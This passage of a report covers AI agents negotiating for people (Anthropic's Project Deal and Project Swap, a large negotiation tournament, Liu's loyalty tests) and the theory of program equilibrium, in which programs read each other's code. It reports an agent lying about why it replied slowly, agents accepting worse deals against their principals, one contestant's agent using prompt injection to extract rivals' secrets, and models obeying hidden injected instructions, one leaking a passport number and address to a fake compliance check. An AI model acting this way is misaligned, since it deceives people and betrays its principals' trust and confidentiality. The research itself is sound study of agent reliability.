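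Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees taking part did not know how the markets differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and exchanged the goods.

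The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
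| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price estimates come from 782 deals across all four markets. They are large relative to the median price of $12. Together, they imply that an item costs about $5 more when Opus sells it to Haiku than when Haiku sells it to Opus. In one case, the same employee sold the same broken bicycle to the same colleague for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Anthropic cautions that it did not assign the deals at random, so the estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

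The people with weaker agents did not notice. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence of how well an agent has represented its principal, because the principal rarely sees the deal that a better agent would have made.

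Asking for hard bargaining had no significant effect on whether employees' items sold, the prices they received or the prices they paid. Sellers who asked for it did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher prices they had named in their interviews. With only 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The agents followed instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it stayed in character, weeping over a folding bicycle. Gaps in the agents' knowledge caused more trouble. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, falsely said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. Neither principal stood to gain from this falsehood, so a rule against bluffing for advantage would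 not have covered it.

Forty-six per cent of the participants were willing to pay for such a service, but they were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. One participant wanted his coworkers to think of him as nice and not as a haggler, so an agent that bargained with them for every dollar would not have represented him faithfully.

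### Project Swap and the limits of a short conversation

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) directly tested how much an agent knows about its principal. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare their ranking with the agent's.

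The agent put 61 per cent of the pairs of books in the same order as its principal did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It is still a weak basis for trading, because even a completely loyal agent will give away the wrong book if it has its principal's preferences in the wrong order.

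The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants. In this setting, interviewing the principals for longer might help them more than giving them a more skilled negotiator.

Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did, as in Project Deal. The instructions may have had some effect, since 凤凰网 reports a slight advantage for agents told to be tough and unsparing.

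Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that ranked lower on their lists so that every participant would get one. The organisers wanted everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy, so the principals may well have approved. In an ordinary market, an agent that did this would be disloyal unless its principal had chosen it for its generosity.

### Friendly and forceful agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger tournament, in which an agent's style had clearer effects. The researchers invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations, including the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice. The researchers had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, score each set of instructions from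 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness on one's own behalf).

Warm agents did better overall because they reached agreement more often. But in the rental and job scenarios, where the parties had several issues to settle, they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents got more from each deal but more often failed to reach one. A faced the same trade-off in the $100 example.

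These findings are compatible with those of Project Deal. A study of 180,000 negotiations can detect effects too small to detect among 69 people. The contestants had also tested and refined detailed instructions, while Anthropic's employees had made a brief request in an interview. But the contestants chose their own wording, so the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways. The agents had no memory of earlier encounters, so they could not benefit from a reputation. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that Curhan, one of the researchers, suspects warmth matters less when one side has very poor alternatives.

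The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job scenarios first reasoned step by step about its goals, its walk-away terms and the other side's likely priorities. Its instructions were to keep all of this hidden, but it still received the second-highest satisfaction rating from the agents it dealt with. At least among AI agents, a negotiator can hide its position and still leave a good impression.

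### Keeping the principal's secrets

Another contestant's agent obtained such secrets by prompt injection, which means sending text that a language model mistakes for instructions it should follow. Opposing agents revealed the offers they were prepared to make, and when one proposed something worse than it had revealed, the agent replied "How am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular book on negotiation. The agent was among the best in the tournament at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for opponents' satisfaction. A language model can keep information private only if it can resist prompt injection.

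Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to measure how often they give secrets away. Liu counted a negotiation as a faithful success if the agent made a deal within its mandate, or made no deal where none was possible, and breached no duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The models' success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. A simple program that Liu wrote with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built succeeded in 92 per cent of negotiations. Of the 13,755 agreements that the models reached, 48 per cent involved at least one breach, so a high rate of agreement does not show that an agent is faithful.

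All but one of the models revealed their principal's limit to the other side more often than they accepted terms beyond it. In one case, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model in the study, asked for $165 but added that its principal would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider settled at $145.

Liu estimated the effect of such a remark by adding a single sentence to the simple program's messages that stated its limit. The program won on average 70 per cent of the gain available to its principal without the sentence, and nothing with it. This is close to a worst case, because Liu had scripted the opponent to offer exactly the disclosed limit and hold to it, while current language models often fail to exploit what they learn. In a similar test with two of the language models, the sentence reduced the model's winnings by about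 30 per cent of the available gain. That figure covers only negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and in which the model had not already revealed its limit.

The models were also vulnerable to prompt injection. When the other side's message contained a hidden instruction, they followed it in 5 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. One model gave away its principal's passport number and home address to satisfy a fake compliance check.

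Liu tried some remedies on one model. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. A program that blocked unauthorised commitments prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it could not stop disclosures because it did not read the messages. Liu tested none of the leading commercial models and switched off extended reasoning where a model offered it, so the failure rates may be lower for the strongest agents.

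### When one side has the better agent

Differences in ability between agents can move money from one principal to the other even when both agents are loyal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes simulated retail sales in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they would have in an even match. The buyer's gap in Project Deal was much larger, at about 12 per cent of the mean price, so the size of the disadvantage evidently depends on the market and the models. A weak agent can also harm its principal by ignoring the mandate. In one case from the Stanford research, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on a phone, but his agent committed him to $900.

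Specialised negotiating programs can outperform language models. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) compared nine language models with such programs in a simulated freight market, where shippers and carriers bargained over prices before a matching procedure paired them. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. All nine models ran on a single workstation and the largest had 72 billion parameters, so the study did not test the best language models available. One model also repeatedly ran out of time on that workstation.

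The freight market also showed that one-on-one tests can miss the effects of competition. A program trained in isolated negotiations beat all its rivals when carriers like itself were scarce, but when shippers were scarce and it had to compete for them, the share of negotiations in which it found a partner fell from 62 to 16 per cent. Most of Liu's and Vaccaro's evidence comes from two-party talks without rivals, and an agent that does well in those may do badly in a crowded market.

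Vaccaro sees two possible effects on inequality, according to 凤凰网. Capable models could give professional bargaining skill to people who have no time to learn it and cannot afford to hire a negotiator. But if the people with the most resources use the strongest agents, they could widen their existing advantage. Project Deal gives some reason to worry about the second effect, since people who do not notice a loss will not look for a better agent.

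### Agents for governments

An older line of research uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and make agreements that nobody enforces. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022) compared agents that could negotiate over their moves with agents that chose moves by the same method but could not negotiate. The negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as the others under one set of rules for making proposals, and 1.56 times as often under another.

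These results are thin evidence about real diplomacy, and they give no basis for estimating how faithfully an agent would represent a state in a crisis. Each player in the game has one fixed goal and can see the whole board, so the agents never had to find out what their principal wanted. A government's mandate would come from ministers and departments that disagree among themselves, and it might change with an election. The markets for books and bicycles do not help much either, because a participant who fails to agree keeps what he has, while a government may face a war.

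### What reading the other side's instructions would reveal

No agent in these markets and tournaments could inspect the program or instructions of the agent it faced, so the deal rates and fairness ratings do not show whether code transparency would make agents more honest or trusting. Researchers have to test that with models that do read each other's programs.

The experiments do point to a practical difficulty. A language-model agent usually receives its mandate as text, and that text includes the reservation value. If the first engineering firm let the other side read everything its agent had read, the second firm would learn that $2 million was enough. If both firms did so, neither would have this advantage over the other, and their agents would only have to divide the $6 million gain. Each firm would still prefer to see the other's text while keeping its own private.

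A firm that expected the other side to read its agent's instructions would also have a reason to misstate the terms it would accept. It could tell the agent to refuse anything below $5 million, even though it would accept $2 million. The agent could then state its minimum truthfully and obey its instructions. Reading the agent's code would confirm both but could not reveal that the firm was bluffing.

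## Cooperation between programs that can read each other

Suppose the two engineering firms leave the decision in their Prisoner's Dilemma to programs. Each program receives the exact code that the other firm will run, then returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the firms get the usual payoffs. Researchers call this a program game. Each firm chooses a program instead of an action, and a program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

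Tennenholtz named the idea "program equilibrium" in 2004, after work by McAfee, Howard and Rubinstein. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Early writers disagreed about what players would do in such a game. The economist Ken Binmore also imagined players exchanging descriptions of their programs in the 1980s, but he still thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was irrational.

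The rules must cover programs that run forever and so never return an action. Researchers either admit only programs that halt or treat endless running as defection. Some programs must also refer to their own source code, which they can do even if nobody supplies it, because a program can reproduce its own source code.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The oldest solution is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot. If both firms submit CliqueBot, both programs cooperate and each firm gets 3. If one firm switches to a different program, CliqueBot defects against it, and that firm gets 1 if its new program defects or 0 if it cooperates. Neither firm therefore gains by switching.

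The firms play only once and have no court to enforce a promise. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, because a firm that changes its program also changes what the other program does. In the ordinary game, a firm that switches to defection still gets the other firm's cooperation and earns 5, but no program can earn 5 against CliqueBot.

This equilibrium breaks easily. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds a comment to one copy. The comment has no effect on what the program does, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each firm's payoff drops from 3 to 1. The same happens if one firm writes its program in C++ and the other in Python. Two firms that have never met are unlikely to write the same text by chance. A firm could add a list of other acceptable programs, but its staff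 would have to find and approve each one in advance.

### A program that looks for a proof

A more flexible program would base its choice on what the other program does, however that program is written. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The idea began with unpublished work by Vladimir Slepnev, and Barasz and colleagues published it under the name FairBot. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so a theory of arithmetic can prove statements about what a program will do.

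CooperateBot always cooperates, and its source code makes this easy to prove, so DupocBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so it cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, and DupocBot defects. For the same reason, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The hard case is DupocBot against another DupocBot. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. It seems that neither search can succeed until the other has, so both should fail and both programs should defect. Critch and colleagues put this case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95 per cent predicted defection.

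They were wrong. If the searches are long enough, both programs cooperate.

### How Löb's theorem resolves the circle

The explanation is a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ P for "the system proves P", and write □P for the arithmetical statement that a proof of P exists. Löb's theorem is then:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P

In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true (□P → P), then it can prove P itself. A consistent system, even a sound one, therefore cannot prove □P → P for every statement. If it could prove this for "1 = 2", Löb's theorem would give it a proof that 1 = 2.

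Now let P be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot.

1. If a proof of P exists, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates. So □P → P.
2. This follows from DupocBot's text alone, so the system can prove it: ⊢ (□P → P).
3. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ P. A proof that DupocBot cooperates with itself exists.
4. Both searches find this proof, and both programs cooperate.

The proof avoids the infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself, rather than tracing one search inside another. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then P", so that Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can then prove that Ψ is provable, and combining that with Ψ gives a proof of P. We already know that a proof of P would make P true, so P is true. We have now shown that if Ψ is provable, then P holds, which is what Ψ states. This argument is therefore a proof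 of Ψ, and since Ψ is provable, P follows.

The two programs do not need to be copies. Let A be the statement that one firm's program cooperates, and B the statement that the other's does. The two programs' texts guarantee □A → B and □B → A. Together these imply □(A and B) → (A and B), so A and B are both provable by Löb's theorem. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs can be written in different languages and even use different proof systems, within limits.

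The same reasoning does not prove that both programs will defect. DupocBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation but contains no instruction about proofs of defection, so only cooperation can be self-fulfilling in this way.

Another objection concerns timing. Suppose the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Once one program has finished its proof, its answer can no longer affect the other's, so it seems it would do better to print "defect" and collect 5. Critch replies that this outcome is logically impossible. A program that defected at the last moment would be a different program, and DupocBot would have found no proof that it cooperates. The firm chooses its program before the programs read each other, and choosing one that defects at the last moment earns the firm 1.

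### Searches that have to stop

The argument so far assumes that DupocBot can determine whether a proof of any length exists. No computer program can do this in general. A real DupocBot needs a limit, so let DupocBot(k) check every string of up to k characters and defect if none is a proof that the other program cooperates.

Löb's original theorem does not cover limited searches, since the proof it promises might be longer than k. Critch proved a version that does, in a preprint that became a journal article in 2019. Write □ₙP for "P has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. For a proof system that can check its own proofs efficiently, and any computable f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k:

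if ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), then for some k₂, ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k)

If the system can prove that, for all k beyond some point, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then it can prove p(k) for every sufficiently large k. The logarithm appears because writing down the number k takes a number of characters proportional to log k. For DupocBot, p(k) is the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself, and f(k) is k. The theorem therefore applies, and two DupocBots cooperate if their search limits are high enough. With a limit of ten characters, no relevant proof fits, so they defect.

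Critch also extended the result to pairs of different programs. He calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and if its proof limit grows suitably with the length of the other program. Any two fair programs cooperate once their limits are large enough. Firms that use such programs therefore need to agree on the fairness principle, but their code can differ.

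Computing time is a serious problem, because checking every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorem holds for any search order. If both searches start with the known proof of cooperation, they end in a fraction of a second. This works for programs that people design to be easy to reason about, but other programs may have no short proof. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that no method can verify the behaviour of every possible program.

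DupocBot also earns only 3 against CooperateBot, when it could safely earn 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. DupocBot passes both, so it and PrudentBot cooperate. But no program can be best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write a program that defects against X alone and cooperates with everything else.

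### Trusting by default

CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection", reverses DupocBot's rule. It searches for a proof that the other program will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. CupodBot defects against itself, even though it seems friendlier than DupocBot and never defects against a program that cooperates. Finding a proof that it defects against itself would make it defect, so the bounded theorem guarantees that such a proof exists and that a long enough search finds it.

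Two CupodBots with very short searches cooperate because neither can prove that the other will defect. With longer searches, they both defect. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could behave the same way if they cooperate mainly because they understand each other poorly. They advise institutions to adopt rules like DupocBot's before revealing their inner workings. Better understanding can also make an expectation of defection self-fulfilling.

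In 2022 Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the two meet, but they could not prove it. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions. But ordinary proof systems do not treat the symbols for the two actions alike, so swapping the symbols in a valid proof might not produce another valid proof of the same length.

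Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the conjecture for a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1. The axiom leaves open which is which. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Swapping the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
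2. If a program's search succeeds, the matching search by its mirror image also succeeds, and if one fails, so does the other. Replacing both programs in a match with their mirror images therefore reverses both actions.
3. CupodBot is DupocBot's mirror image. Replacing both programs in their match gives the same match with the players in opposite seats, so CupodBot's action must be the opposite of DupocBot's.
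4. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. It must therefore defect, and CupodBot must cooperate.

This holds for every search limit k. Both searches fail, so each program falls back on its default. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot cannot find a proof that it does. The table gives the payoffs for long searches, with the row program's payoff first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot |
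|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| DefectBot | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| CupodBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months.

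The work revealed a mistake in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program defects", and they expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that with a long enough search it defects against every program. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of the statement would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the whole statement would be true. Löb's theorem therefore guarantees that such a proof exists, whatever the other program does. Specialists misjudged a program of about six lines, so principals with much longer programs should expect to make similar mistakes.

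The outcomes of some matches are still unknown. Suppose a program searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot, defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Its search fails against DupocBot, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove, within its own limit on proof length, that the other program's search fails. Whether it can depends on an open question in logic about how many symbols a system needs to prove that it has no short contradictions.

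### Running the other program

A program can also find out what another will do by running it. But if two programs simply run each other, each run starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program called ε-grounded FairBot, which has a small probability ε of cooperating immediately, without running the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program with FairBot's text as input and copies the result.

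When two of these programs meet, one may run the other, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the average number of runs is 1/ε. The chance of more than n runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.1, the chain has ten runs on average and exceeds 100 runs about once in 38,000 cases. The last run always cooperates, and each earlier run copies the action of the next, so both programs cooperate with probability 1.

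A firm might try to exploit the small chance of unconditional cooperation by submitting DefectBot. With probability ε, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and the firm gets 5. Otherwise FairBot runs DefectBot, which defects, so FairBot defects too and the firm gets 1. The firm's expected payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is no more than the 3 it would get from cooperating if ε is at most 1/2.

But a firm can also submit a program that chooses at random. Whatever program the firm submits, it cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot with some probability p. A simulated copy receives the same input as the real program and cannot tell that it is a simulation, so it cooperates with probability p as well. ε-grounded FairBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Averaging over the four outcomes gives the deviating firm

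1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

This expression equals 1 + 4ε at p = 0 and 3 at p = 1. It is a downward-opening curve in p, so full cooperation is best only if the slope at p = 1, which is 1 − 3ε, is not negative. This requires ε to be at most 1/3. Checking only that full cooperation beats constant defection is not enough, because with ε = 0.4 constant defection earns 2.6 but a program that cooperates five times in six earns about 3.02. The limit depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a version of the game in which a lone defector gets 4.

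Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The firms play only once, but the simulated rounds take the place of repetition. The thresholds for cooperation also match. In a repeated game where each round counts for γ times the one before, 1 − γ corresponds to ε. As in the repeated game described earlier, constant defection gains nothing if γ is at least 1/2. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. This gains nothing if 5 ≤ 3 + 3γ, so γ must be at least 2/3, which corresponds to ε of at most 1/3.

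Simulation also works with programs that nobody understands. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, but another program can still run the network. To do so, that program needs a complete working copy and enough computing power.

Firms might choose different methods without consulting each other. Oesterheld proved that ε-grounded FairBot and DupocBot cooperate. If DupocBot cooperates, ε-grounded FairBot always does too, either by chance or by copying. A proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates is therefore self-fulfilling, so Löb's theorem applies again. PrudentBot also cooperates with them if its additional test allows for the small chance that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them. These results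 make cooperation between independently chosen programs much more plausible than the CliqueBot equilibrium does, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Simulation with three or more programs

With more than two players, Oesterheld's method may never finish running. With three, each program has two others to run, so each run starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average. If ε is below 1/2, this is more than one, and the number of runs can grow without end.

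A program could avoid this by picking one opponent at random and running only that one. Cooper and colleagues use a three-player game to show why this may not be enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. If both cooperate, all three players get 6. Player 1 can leave these payoffs alone or transfer 3 between players 2 and 3. If only player 2 defects, it gets 11, and even if player 1 takes 3 away, it keeps 8, which is more than the 6 it gets by cooperating. To make the defection unprofitable, player 3 must defect as well, which leaves player 2 with 5 after player 1 takes 3 away. But player 1 then has to know which of the two started it. If it runs only one opponent and sees a defection, it cannot tell whether that player is cheating or punishing a cheater.

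Their solution uses a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats that count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened versions of the sequence, which places them in earlier rounds. Every simulation has fewer rounds behind it than the program that started it, so the process ends. Each program then has the whole history and can identify which program defected first.

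Cooper and colleagues proved that, with this shared sequence, simulation can sustain any achievable outcome in which every player gets more than the others could limit it to. Without the sequence, programs that rely on simulation can sustain all of these outcomes in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects from each player's action, as in the three-player example, but not in every game. Exactly which outcomes they can sustain in other games is an open question.

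### The folk theorem and the choice it leaves open

Rubinstein and Tennenholtz both proved general theorems about what program equilibria can achieve. Tennenholtz's theorem uses each player's minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is 1, because a firm can always defect and the other firm can do nothing worse than defect too. The theorem is:

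A program equilibrium can achieve a set of payoffs if and only if each player gets at least its minimax payoff and some combination of the players' strategies, which may be independently randomized, produces those payoffs.

Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results for repeated games. The proof for two players extends the idea behind CliqueBot. The players can agree on any pair of strategies that gives each of them at least its minimax payoff. Each program plays its strategy from the pair if the other program's text is the agreed one, and otherwise plays the strategy that holds the other player to its minimax payoff. A player that submits a different program gets at most its minimax payoff, so neither gains by switching. Conversely, no equilibrium gives a player less than its minimax payoff, because the player could secure that much with a program that ignores the other's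 text.

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet proved a related theorem in 2010. They were mainly interested in commitments between human institutions, such as contracts. As Critch and colleagues explain, the programs in Tennenholtz's model can make random choices as they run. In the 2010 model, the programs are deterministic, but the people who submit them can choose between programs at random and decide whether to let others read them.

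The theorem covers many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of these are program equilibria:

| First firm's program | Second firm's program | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | CliqueBot | 3, 3 |
| DefectBot | DefectBot | 1, 1 |
| Cooperates if the second program has the agreed text, otherwise defects | Defects 60 per cent of the time if the first program has the agreed text, otherwise always | 1.2, 4.2 |

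No program earns more than 1 against DefectBot, so a firm that expects to face DefectBot may as well submit it too. In the lopsided equilibrium, the second firm gets three and a half times as much as the first, even though the first firm's agent is faithful and both programs are fully visible. The first firm keeps its program because it gets 1.2 and would get at most 1 if it changed.

Code transparency solves one of the problems that Fearon identified. In the $100 example, a surprise attack is worth $55 to the attacker and leaves the other side with $5. An even split gives each side $50, and a fight that both start is worth $30 to each. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. If programs controlled the decision to attack, two DupocBots would keep the peace. Programs could just as well enforce a 60–40 split, or any other division that gives each side at least $30.

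Simulations give some evidence about which equilibrium programs might reach. Duclaux and colleagues found every equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma between eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and DefectBot. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, partial cooperation and complete defection. The researchers then simulated populations in which programs met at random and the more successful ones became more common. Every simulated population reached full cooperation. When the researchers added two more programs, 97.5 per cent did. DupocBot often shared the final population with CooperateBot, since the two earn the same when everyone cooperates. DupocBot has the advantage if a defector arrives, because DefectBot can exploit CooperateBots.

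This is encouraging for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one cooperative outcome stands out and both sides get the same from it. It offers little guidance when principals prefer different deals. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like theirs turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems but don't resolve those problems. In the earlier dispute between two fairness rules, each firm's program might agree only if it can prove that the firm will get the share its own rule assigns. Both firms would then get nothing, even if each program read the other's condition correctly.

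## How much must be visible, and can AI systems be read?

CliqueBot and DupocBot need the other program's complete code, which few firms would give a rival. A firm might instead let the other side question its agent for an hour, or say which company's model the agent uses. The other side's agent would then have partial transparency, meaning it learns something about the program but not all of it. Whether partial transparency allows cooperation depends on what the agent learns, and on what anyone can find out about a working AI system.

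### Changes that the other side cannot see

Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory of program games to partial transparency. In their model, each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief lists the programs the other side might have submitted, with a probability for each. Under full transparency, the true program has a probability of 1. With no transparency, the belief is the same whichever program the other side submitted.

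An undetectable deviation is a change in a program's behaviour that leaves what the other party observes unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player "has undetectable deviations" if it can always make such a change. Whatever program the player starts with, whatever belief that program receives and whatever action the player wants, there must be another program that takes the action and looks the same to the other side. Their theorem is:

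If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

"Pure" means that the players do not choose at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose two programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate, so each firm gets 3.
2. The first firm can replace its program with one that defects but looks the same to the second program.
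3. The second program receives the same input as before, so it still cooperates.
4. The first firm now gets 5. It has gained by switching, so the two programs were not in equilibrium after all.

An outcome in which only one firm cooperates also fails, because that firm can switch to defection and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection remains stable because two DefectBots ignore what they observe. Cooperation between CliqueBots is stable only because each program reacts to a change in the other, and neither can react to a change it can't detect.

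Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if only the first firm has undetectable deviations, its action in any pure equilibrium must be its best reply to the second firm's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that reply is always defection, so the second firm does better by defecting too. One opaque agent is therefore enough to bring back mutual defection, even if the other agent's code is completely open.

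The theorem's condition is hard to meet, however, because the player needs a disguise for every program. Suppose each firm learns only whether the other's program is an exact copy of CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots can still cooperate on the basis of this single yes-or-no answer, because no other program can produce a "yes". A long report on the other firm's agent would be less useful than this answer if that firm could make its agent defect without changing anything in the report.

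### Experiments between the two extremes

To study intermediate cases, Duclaux and colleagues used the eight programs from their earlier simulations. Each program received a belief about its opponent and cooperated if that belief made it likely enough that the opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. They call the required probability the program's caution. They measured transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that observing the opponent removed. In one set of tests, programs looked similar if they behaved similarly towards the other programs, and in another, if their code had a similar structure.

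Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and observations of behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for observations of behaviour and 0.07 for observations of code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges of low transparency where they kept cycling.

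A program with low caution therefore needs little information. But unlike DupocBot, it may cooperate with a defector, because its actual opponent may not be one of the programs it expected to cooperate.

We can learn little about real negotiations from the exact thresholds. Both players knew the list of eight programs and could not add to it. A real firm could write a program that produced the same observation as DupocBot and then defected, and the theorem is about players with that freedom. The single threshold also depends on an assumption about the open question in logic that left some matches between programs unsettled. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but not at one clear point. Duclaux and colleagues did not try to prove that more transparency always permits at least as much cooperation.

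### Cooperation based on similarity

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reduced the information each agent gets to a single number that measures how different the two agents' policies are. Each agent cooperates if its number is small, and neither sees any code. In the simplest example, each firm chooses the threshold below which its agent cooperates. Each agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

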